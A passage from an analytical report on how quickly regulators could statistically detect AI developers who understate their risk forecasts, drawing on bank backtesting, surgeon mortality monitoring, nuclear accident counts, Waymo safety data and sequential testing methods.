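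The low power was already known. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports a finding from Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995) that one year of data gives a 65% chance of catching a bank with k = 3, and two years give about 90%. Campbell gives the one-year cut-off as eight exceedances. But in the Committee's table, the power is 48% for eight and 62.5% for seven, so the 65% was probably calculated with a cut-off of seven.

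The Committee chose the multipliers to correct for how much a bank's record suggests it has understated its risk. Five exceedances in 250 days is a rate of 2%, twice the stated 1%. If trading losses follow a bell curve, the loss a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days. The multiplier for five exceedances is therefore three times 1.14, or about 3.4.

This would exactly cancel the benefit of understating risk if the number of exceedances always matched the true rate. Because that number varies by chance, the increase cancels only part of the benefit. The next table shows the average result for a bank that understates its losses, assuming that losses follow a bell curve and the supervisor always applies the increase.

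| Optimism factor k | Stated loss, compared with an accurate bank | Average multiplier | Average capital, compared with an accurate bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 3 | 81% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 5 | 71% | 3.94 | 91% |

Without the steps, a bank with k = 3 would hold 19% less capital than an accurate bank, but with them it holds 4% less. The supervisor never has to decide whether the bank is optimistic, and an accurate bank holds on average less than 2% extra capital because of bad luck. But a bank still gains slightly by understating its risk, and it gains more at k = 5 because the multiplier stops at four. Consistent with this, Begley and colleagues found that real banks understated their risk more often after their capital had fallen.

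This calculation leaves out that in the red zone the supervisor should also investigate and the bank must start improving its model immediately. In the yellow zone, the supervisor can waive the increase if the bank shows that its model is sound. One way to show this is to test each trading unit separately. If ten units each state their own 1-in-100 loss, the expected number of exceedances is 25 a year in total, compared with 2.5 for the whole bank. A market move can cause losses in several units at once, so the exceedances are not independent, but they help the bank find the unit with the faulty model.

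Campbell adds that a count of exceedances doesn't show their timing. A bank with exceedances on four consecutive days stays in the green zone, although an accurate model with independent exceedances would have such a run in only about one year in 400,000. The bank's model probably reacted too slowly to a change in the market. One test Campbell reviews therefore compares how often an exceedance follows another exceedance with how often it follows an ordinary day.

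Clustering can add to the evidence about an AI developer as well as weaken it. If a developer has a breach, leaves its next forecast unchanged and then has another breach through the same weakness, the second breach is evidence that the developer doesn't update its forecasts, even if the two breaches count as one event in a test of k.

The steps have survived later reforms. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since 2022, sets multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00, so the largest increase is still one third. It also requires banks to count exceedances twice, once using their actual profits and losses and once using those they would have had if they had not traded during the day. The larger count determines the zone, so a bank cannot choose the lower one. A regulator of AI developers could likewise count incidents both by organisation breached and by underlying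 fault and use the larger count, although it would have to set the thresholds for that count to avoid extra false alarms.

### Most surgeons operate too rarely

In June 2013, England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Kate Walker and colleagues calculated in *The Lancet* how many operations it takes to detect a surgeon whose patients die at twice the normal rate, and compared that number with surgeons' actual caseloads.

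*Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that heart surgeons typically perform about 100 operations a year, while surgeons who remove bowel cancers perform about ten. A bowel surgeon would need ten times that number, or ten years of operations, for even 60% power, at which the test misses two in five poor performers. With three years of data, about three quarters of surgeons had done enough heart or hip fracture operations to reach 60% power, compared with 17% for bowel cancer and 9% for operations to remove part of the oesophagus or stomach. Five years of data raised the last two shares to about a third.

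In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise with the published data for six types of operation. The death rates and operations per surgeon below come from their data, which cover about two to three years for some operations, and the last two columns are calculated. R is the number of deaths expected at the national rate, and the sample-size formula requires R = 9 for 80% power to detect a doubled rate.

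| Operation | National death rate | Operations per surgeon | Expected deaths (R) | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus or stomach cancer | 4.5% | 23 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | 1.7 | 300 |
| Planned repair of the aorta | 2.2% | 32 | 0.7 | 410 |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | 0.2 | 2,300 |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | 0.06 | 11,000 |
| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% | 75 | 0.05 | 13,000 |

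Most of these surgeons have records at most about as informative as the running example's after three years. Harrison and colleagues doubt that a thyroid surgeon could do enough operations in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting a death rate even five times the national one. They conclude that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. By the same reasoning, a developer with R = 0.05 and no incidents has given almost no evidence that its forecasts are honest rather than optimistic.

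However, part of the low power comes from the choice of test. Harrison and colleagues report about 20% power to detect a colon surgeon with three times the national death rate after 55 operations. Flagging surgeons at seven deaths would give that power, but an average surgeon would reach seven only 0.1% of the time, and the test is meant to allow a 2.5% false alarm rate. Flagging at five deaths would raise the power to 56%, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. Regulators with few events should calculate their thresholds exactly, because approximate limits can waste much of their limited evidence.

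Walker's team suggested pooling three or five years of data for the less common operations. According to Healio (2013), a medical news site, they warned that pooled data may be inaccurate because a surgeon's skill and practice can change over that time. For operations that most surgeons perform too rarely to be judged individually, they recommended publishing results by surgical team or hospital.

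A hospital's record grows faster than a single surgeon's, but it reflects the average of all its surgeons. Take five bowel surgeons at one hospital, each with ten operations a year and a normal death rate of 3%. If all five have twice that rate, the hospital's total reveals the problem in about six years, compared with 30 years for one surgeon's record. If only one has twice the normal rate, the hospital's death rate is just 20% above normal, and detecting that would take more than a century. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that other surgeons' good results can hide a poor surgeon, and suggest regular appraisals and feedback to find one.

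They also suggest measuring more common outcomes that matter to patients, such as complications, readmissions or how well patients function afterwards. If a complication follows 20% of colon operations, we would expect 11 complications in 55 operations, which is enough to detect a doubled rate. But a surgeon whose patients have many minor complications does not necessarily have many deaths.

### Nuclear accidents depend on how people count

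To predict how often a reactor's core will be badly damaged, engineers list the sequences of failures that could lead to such damage and multiply the probabilities of the steps in each sequence. For existing reactors, typical results range from about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide. At these rates, the expected number of core-damage accidents over that time was between 0.15 and 1.45.

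Three core-melt accidents are well known: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five. Some people leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design differed from Western reactors. Others would add accidents in which some fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The table shows how much these choices change the accident rate, using 14,500 reactor-years for every count.

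| What counts as an event | Events | Chance of at least this many at one in 10,000 | Chance at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 43% | 1.0% |
| The three well-known accidents | 3 | 18% | 0.05% |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 1.6% | Less than one in a million |
| The three accidents and the four earlier ones | 7 | 0.08% | Less than one in a million |

The record is inconsistent with an average of one in 100,000 under every counting rule, but whether it is also inconsistent with one in 10,000 depends on the rule. Counting the three Fukushima reactors as independent events overstates the evidence because the same tsunami cut the power to all of them. Counting the breaches in Irregular's tests as independent overstated the evidence in the same way. The case for including the earlier accidents is stronger if the forecast covers any melting of fuel than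 if it covers only modern commercial designs.

None of these results shows that a particular plant's forecast is wrong. A forecast of one in 100,000 may be right for one plant even if the world average is ten times higher, and that plant's own record, perhaps 40 years without an accident, would be almost as likely at either rate.

Bayesian re-estimates after Fukushima also depend on how the accident is counted and which years are included. With a Gamma(2, 2) prior and a forecast of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the two earlier accidents give an estimate of k = 1.16 just before Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one event raises k to 1.45, and counting it as three raises it to 2.03. If the outsider uses only the last ten years, about 4,400 reactor-years, k rises from 0.82 to 1.23 or 2.05. Depending on these choices, the same accident raises the estimated risk by between 25% and 150%.

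With few accidents to study, the industry relies mainly on data about parts. Pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough for engineers to check the probability of each step in an accident. The method is weaker when engineers combine those steps. Suppose two generators each fail to start one time in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if one emergency in a thousand brings a flood that disables both, the true figure is about eleven times as high, and engineers could not detect this from years of accurate data on single generators. Tokson's proposal to estimate extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities of steps has the same weakness, as would a developer's forecast that multiplied the failure rates of its safeguards.

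### Self-driving cars got their events by driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would need to cover to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

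Human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance. When three deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is 5%, as it was for a developer with R = 1 and k = 3.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. At the time, Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. They called for new testing methods and for regulations designed to change with the technology.

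Fleets are now much larger than the one in the example. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and is now its sister company, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas by June 2026. At the current pace Waymo reports, more than 4 million miles a week, its cars would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so counting them produced a result sooner. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes when 58 would be expected. With three events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right. Luck could plausibly explain the difference only if that benchmark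 were more than six times too high.

These are Waymo's own figures, and the comparison depends on how Waymo adjusts for where and when its cars drive. But the result has been stable as the mileage has grown. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Kalra and Paddock note that official statistics may miss about a quarter of the injuries that human drivers cause. A benchmark that left out those injuries would make human drivers look safer than they are.

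Waymo's record in Atlanta shows that frequent outcomes can reveal a difference in safety sooner than rare ones. Over 5.4 million miles there, Waymo would have had about 1.2 serious crashes at the human rate, and it had none. A fleet no better than human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result, so it is very weak evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes. But crashes in which an airbag deployed were 94% less frequent than at the human rate, crashes with any injury were 86% less frequent, and both differences were statistically significant.

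Death rates remain much harder to assess. Over 271 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 national rate would cause about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million. Reaching 8.8 billion miles would take roughly another 40 years at the current pace. The national rate also includes motorcycles, lorries and rural roads, so it is an imperfect benchmark for city taxis.

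Most of the new evidence came from carrying passengers, after regulators had allowed the cars on the road. Regulators could accept this because a single crash harms few people and they could withdraw permission if the early results were bad. The same approach would work for an AI precursor event such as a small breach, where more use of a model produces more evidence with tolerable harm, but not for an event that a regulator cannot allow even once.

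### Which fields had more events than AI would supply?

The table compares how fast evidence accumulates in each field. The first column of figures gives the number of events expected each year if the forecast or benchmark is correct. The second gives the time needed for 80% power to detect a true rate three times higher, assuming independent events.

| Record | Expected events per year | Time to detect k = 3 |
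|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fleet, serious crashes | 44 | About three weeks |
| One bank, exceedances | 2.5 | 1.2 years |
| Waymo's fleet, deaths | 2.3 | 1.3 years |
| One colon surgeon, deaths | 0.55 | 5.3 years |
| One AI developer, running example | 0.33 | 8.7 years |
| All 440 or so reactors, at one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years | 0.044 | 66 years |

A developer in the running example supplies fewer events than a colon surgeon, and statisticians consider colon surgeons too hard to judge individually. The developer supplies about an eighth as many events as a bank. Only the nuclear industry supplies fewer, even when the records of all the world's reactors are combined.

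Most remedies in these fields provide more events to score. Surgeons' records can cover more years or more colleagues, surgeons and Waymo can use less severe outcomes, and Waymo also drove more miles. AI regulators can only partly copy these remedies, because there are few developers, their methods change quickly, and breaches may be weak evidence about catastrophes.

Only the banks' stepped response has long operated at scale without extra events, and a regulator could apply the same rule to a developer. The Basel Committee starts the yellow zone at the lowest count for which an accurate bank would have at least a 95% chance of seeing that many events or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For a developer with R = 1 after three years, the yellow zone would start at three events and the red zone at six.

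| Events in three years | Zone | Chance if accurate | Chance if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Green | 92% | 42% |
| 3 to 5 | Yellow | 8.0% | 49% |
| 6 or more | Red | 0.06% | 8.4% |

Developers don't hold capital against their risks, so the regulator could instead raise a developer's next forecasts in steps before deciding which safeguards to require. Suppose it leaves forecasts unchanged in the green zone and otherwise multiplies them by the Bayesian estimate of k under the Gamma(2, 2) prior, which is 1.67 after three events and 2 after four. An accurate developer's forecasts would rise by 6% on average, and those of a developer with k = 3 by 61%. The second developer's forecasts would need to rise by 200% to be fully corrected, so 61% is far too little, but the regulator could apply the multiplier after three years instead of nine.

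## What would make the scores informative sooner?

If an outsider stopped each test as soon as there was enough evidence, the average wait for a developer with k = 3 would fall from about nine years to about five in the running example. Scoring milder events that happen ten times as often would cut it to about six months, but the result would cover only those milder events. Forecasts from an independent panel could reveal a threefold disagreement on the first day, though only events could show who is right.

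### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A fixed-length test runs to its planned end even if the answer is clear much earlier. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced an alternative called the sequential probability ratio test. The outsider updates the likelihood ratio as the record grows and stops when it reaches either of two limits. For a false alarm rate of α and a power of 1 − β, the limits are

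Flag if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

Clear if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the outsider flags the developer when the likelihood ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. In the running example, each event triples the ratio and each passing year roughly halves it. This gives the following rules.

| Events so far | Flag if the latest event came within | Clear if no further event has come by |
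|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.3 years |
| 1 | – | 4.0 years |
| 2 | – | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 0.8 years | 7.3 years |
| 4 | 2.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 4.1 years | 10.6 years |
| 6 | 5.7 years | 12.2 years |

The average wait depends on how fast the evidence builds up. If k = 3, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of ln 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 per actual event. When the test stops, the logarithm averages 1.91, because it is about 2.77 in the 80% of cases that end in a flag and −1.56 in the rest. The test therefore takes an average of about 1.91/0.43 = 4.4 actual events.

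This is slightly too low because the last event usually carries the ratio past 16. With that overshoot included, the average is 5.1 events, compared with 9.1 for the exact fixed-length test. The overshoot also lowers the false alarm rate to about 3.5%. For k = 2, the average falls from 18 events to 11. An accurate developer also benefits, since the test for k = 3 reaches a decision about it after 4.6 years on average.

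Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test between two specified hypotheses needs fewer observations on average without making more errors. However, the wait is unpredictable. If k = 3, there is a 13% chance that the test will not have reached a decision after nine years. A developer with k = 1.8 falls between the two hypotheses, so a decision takes nearly seven years on average, and the outsider flags the developer only about a third of the time.

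### What the test would have caught

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the method to old medical records. The records of heart operations on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary ran from 1984 to 1995, and with reasonable limits the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery had appeared. Applied to the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 people, the test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and whom the researchers compared him with. It raised no alarm for a team of heart surgeons in London.

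Police arrested Shipman in 1998, so an alarm in 1985 could have saved many lives. But nobody had data on death rates among family doctors' patients at the time, as Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy*. When researchers later assembled such data for 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999, the test flagged Shipman and eleven others. Many of the other eleven doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the method to choose whom to investigate, and looking carefully for innocent explanations first.

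A developer's own forecasts would set the comparison in advance, so the twelve-year disagreement over Shipman should not arise. Missing data, which were also a problem in that case, are a more serious concern because the test can't stop early if breaches become public months after they happen.

When events are reported too late for earlier checks, an analyst can add them to the current count without raising the false alarm rate, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. But if the analyst later has to withdraw an event, it may already have triggered an alarm. A regulator should therefore confirm whose model caused a breach before counting it, even if that delays the test.

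Drug regulators face similar choices when they monitor side effects. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) finds that requiring a minimum number of events before any alarm can shorten the average time to an alarm without reducing power. Ruling out alarms after only one or two events leaves more of the permitted 5% false-alarm probability for later. In the running example, Wald's test already requires at least three events, because two can raise the ratio only to nine, which is below the alarm threshold.

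A cleared developer might become optimistic later, so a regulator would want to keep watching. If the regulator continued the same running total, three quiet years would offset nearly two later events. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, describes a variant called the risk-adjusted CUSUM, which never lets the logarithm of the ratio fall below zero, so good early results cannot offset a later decline. But this variant never clears anyone, and it will eventually flag an accurate developer by chance.

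### Checking at any time

Wald's test works only if the outsider follows its stopping rule. In practice, regulators, journalists and rival companies would check the scores whenever they liked. The likelihood ratio can still be used this way if the limit is changed slightly. If a developer is accurate, the chance that its ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. The outsider can therefore flag any developer whose ratio reaches 20 and never formally clear anyone.

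With this test, an outsider needs 11.7 years to have an 80% chance of flagging a developer with k = 3, compared with 9.1 years with the fixed-length test. The average wait is shorter, at 7.9 years, because many flags come early. If the developer keeps k = 3, the outsider will almost certainly flag it eventually.

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, extend this freedom to comparisons of two forecasters' scores. Their method calculates an interval for the average difference in score and updates it as results come in. With 95% probability, every one of these intervals contains the true average difference up to that point. The method doesn't assume that events are independent or that their probabilities stay the same.

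In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, Choe and Ramdas's intervals never missed the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals were narrower, but the chance that at least one had been wrong rose far above 5% as the checks continued. In a test on 25,165 real baseball games, betting odds beat the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in average Brier score. The result became clear only after about 10,000 games.

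No developer will have that many breaches. In the running example, with a rival forecast three times as high and the most favourable settings, Choe and Ramdas's formula for the Brier score needs about 240 forecasts on average to reach the 5% level, which would take 60 years at four forecasts a year. The likelihood ratio reaches that level much sooner because it assumes independent events and compares two specific rates. Choe and Ramdas's method would suit outside forecasters who answer thousands of questions, because data are plentiful there and those assumptions are harder to defend.

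The paper's main method also requires bounded scores, so the logarithmic score must be adjusted. The simplest way is to set a minimum probability, but the score is then no longer proper. The paper also includes a rescaled version that stays proper and gives one-sided intervals.

### Asking how many events, instead of whether any will happen

A regulator could ask each year whether a developer will have a precursor event, or how many it will have. Asking how many is more informative because one breach and four breaches would both count as a "yes" to the first question.

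In the running example, the developer expects a third of an event each year, which implies a 28% chance of at least one. If k = 3, the true chance is 63%. The expected gain in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

0.63 × ln(0.63/0.28) + 0.37 × ln(0.37/0.72) = 0.26

per year, compared with 0.43 for counts. The yes/no question keeps about 61% of the information, so the average wait for Wald's test grows by about two thirds, from 4.4 to 7.3 years before overshoot. The fixed-length test would need 13 years instead of nine.

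The loss is larger when events are frequent. With four actual events a year, almost every year has at least one, and a yearly yes/no question keeps only 14% of the information. Shorter periods solve this, since monthly yes/no questions keep 96% at one event a year. Counting events therefore takes little extra effort, as long as everyone agrees on the counting rule beforehand.

### Scoring milder events

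If a developer understates the risk of mild and serious incidents by the same factor, scoring forecasts of mild incidents that happen ten times as often would cut the wait to a tenth. With ten mild incidents a year, a fixed-length test would detect k = 3 in about 11 months, and Wald's test would detect it in about six months on average.

But the answer concerns only mild incidents. Suppose 80% of developers that understate severe events threefold also understate mild ones, as do 30% of developers whose forecasts of severe events are accurate. Then knowing for certain that a developer understates mild events multiplies the odds that it understates severe ones by only 80/30, or about 2.7. A single severe event would triple those odds. If the two kinds of optimism were unrelated, mild events would provide no evidence about a developer's forecasts of severe ones.

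Mild events may be more useful for choosing whom to audit. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that England's health regulator introduced in 2005–06. The board of every health service trust publicly declared whether the trust met a set of core standards. The regulator checked each declaration against the data it had, then inspected the trusts most likely to have hidden a failure. It also inspected a random selection of the others, which could catch failures at trusts whose data looked good.

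The same paper warns about testing many indicators at once. An American hospital rating system labelled 10–15% of hospitals significantly worse than expected and a similar share significantly better. By luck alone, 5% of average hospitals would cross the limits it used in each direction, so a third to a half of the labels were probably wrong. If an AI regulator tracked 20 mild indicators for each of five developers, it should expect about five false alarms even if every forecast were accurate. That many false alarms would be tolerable for deciding whom to audit, but not for imposing penalties.

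### Adding ordinary questions

Developers could also forecast benchmark results, release dates and other ordinary events, like Abaluck's validation events. Such questions are plentiful. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions within a week and resolve them about three months later, as reported in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They estimate that about 4% of the questions needed to be annulled and that the agents resolved about 5% wrongly.

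Even with many questions, it is hard to tell good forecasters from slightly worse ones. In Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse simulated events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reported the true probability, while others added random errors of various sizes. He calculated their logarithmic scores and repeated the experiment a thousand times.

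After 100 questions, a standard significance test detected a fairly large gap in skill less than half the time. A forecaster whose forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. These were ideal conditions, because the questions were independent. A reader of the article objected that a gap too small to show after 100 questions may not matter. Bosse replied that being consistently wrong by ten percentage points does matter, and that even a gap that large is hard to detect.

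Consistent understatement is easier to detect than random error. If a developer reported 15% for events that happen 30% of the time, about 50 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the understatement. But a developer has little reason to understate its forecasts of benchmark results, because doing so doesn't help it win approval. A good record on such questions is therefore weak evidence of honesty, but it makes honest misjudgement a less likely explanation if the developer's risk forecasts later prove too low.

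Automatic resolution would also be risky for rare harms. In a check of 100 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues found one that the agents had resolved as "yes" when the answer was "no". If agents made that error on 1% of forecasts about events with a 1% chance, the number of recorded events would roughly double, and an accurate developer would appear to have k = 2. People should check every supposed incident, which is feasible because there are so few.

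### Asking an independent panel

An independent panel could forecast the same events as the developer. If the developer expects one breach in three years and the panel expects three breaches, the regulator can see the disagreement as soon as both submit their forecasts. It can then ask the developer which safeguards or facts justify the lower figure.

A regulator can also use both forecasts before any outcomes are known. If it considers them equally likely to be right, it should plan for two breaches over three years. If three happen, the likelihood ratio of 3.7 raises the expected number for the next three years to about 2.6. If none happen, the expected number falls to about 1.2.

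A panel fixes the rival forecast in advance, so nobody can choose a convenient k after seeing the record. It doesn't reduce the number of events needed to settle a threefold disagreement, but larger disagreements take fewer events. If the panel is right, Wald's test needs an average of about eleven events for a twofold difference, five for a threefold one and three for a fivefold one.

The panel's value before then depends on its accuracy. Abaluck finds that AI forecasters' scores on ForecastBench have improved but still trail those of superforecasters. The comparison with humans is indirect because the human forecasts come from a single set of questions in July 2024. Abaluck links those forecasts to the 2025–26 models through two older models that answered questions in both periods.

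On Bosse and colleagues' questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. The models clearly had some skill, because about 29% of the events happened and forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. In a separate experiment, splitting questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. Newer models may do better.

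Neither result shows that a panel of superforecasters or AI models can forecast rare harms from AI, because errors about rare events barely affect an average Brier score. Human forecasters have also misjudged AI recently. For example, several expected a much smaller speed-up at Anthropic than METR found.

A panel isn't seeking approval for a deployment, but it may know less than the developer about the systems. Abaluck's evaluators would avoid this problem by reading the companies' internal records. If the panel lacks such access, a developer could reasonably say that it overestimates the risk because it hasn't seen the safeguards. The panel should also submit its forecasts before seeing the developer's, or its members may move their estimates towards the developer's number.

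### How long would the combined designs take?

The table compares the designs under the following assumptions:

- Each developer has one actual precursor event a year and reports either half of that rate (k = 2) or a third of it (k = 3).
- Events are independent, and the outsider learns of each one immediately and counts it correctly.
- The true rate and k stay constant, and developers make no other forecasting errors.
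- The false alarm rate is at most 5% for each test, except where the table gives 1%.
- For fixed-length tests, the figure is the time needed for 80% power. For the other designs, it is the average time to a decision if the developer has the stated k. Wald's test has about 80% power, and the test that flags at a ratio of 20 has no time limit.
- The panel's forecast is k times the developer's and is correct.
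- Milder events happen ten times a year, and the developer understates them by the same k.
- In the pooled design, all five developers have the same k.

| Design | Years if k = 2 | Years if k = 3 | What a flag is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly yes/no questions, fixed length | 28 | 13 | One developer's optimism |
| Counts, fixed length | 18 | 9.1 | One developer's optimism |
| Counts, checked at any time | 17 | 7.9 | One developer's optimism |
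| Counts, Wald's test | 11 | 5.1 | One developer's optimism |
| Counts, Wald's test, independent panel | 11 | 5.1 | The panel being closer to the truth; disagreement visible on day one |
| Counts, Wald's test, five developers tested separately at 1% each | 17 | 8.1 | Optimism at each developer flagged |
| Counts, Wald's test, five developers pooled | 2.2 | 1.0 | Optimism across the industry |
| Counts of milder events, Wald's test | 1.1 | 0.5 | One developer's optimism about milder events |

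A regulator starting today would wait the full time shown in each row, because developers have no record of scored forecasts. If incidents came in groups of three, the waits for counts would roughly triple. The waits are proportional to the time between events, so if severe events came once every five years, Wald's test would take about 26 years for k = 3.

Honest errors would mainly lengthen the shortest waits. If a developer reassesses its risks once a year and is typically wrong by a factor of two, Wald's test needs an average of about two yearly rounds for k = 3 and four or five for k = 2, even with unlimited events. The half-year wait for milder events would become at least two years. Beyond a few events a year, a regulator would gain more from asking for fresh risk assessments than from counting more incidents.
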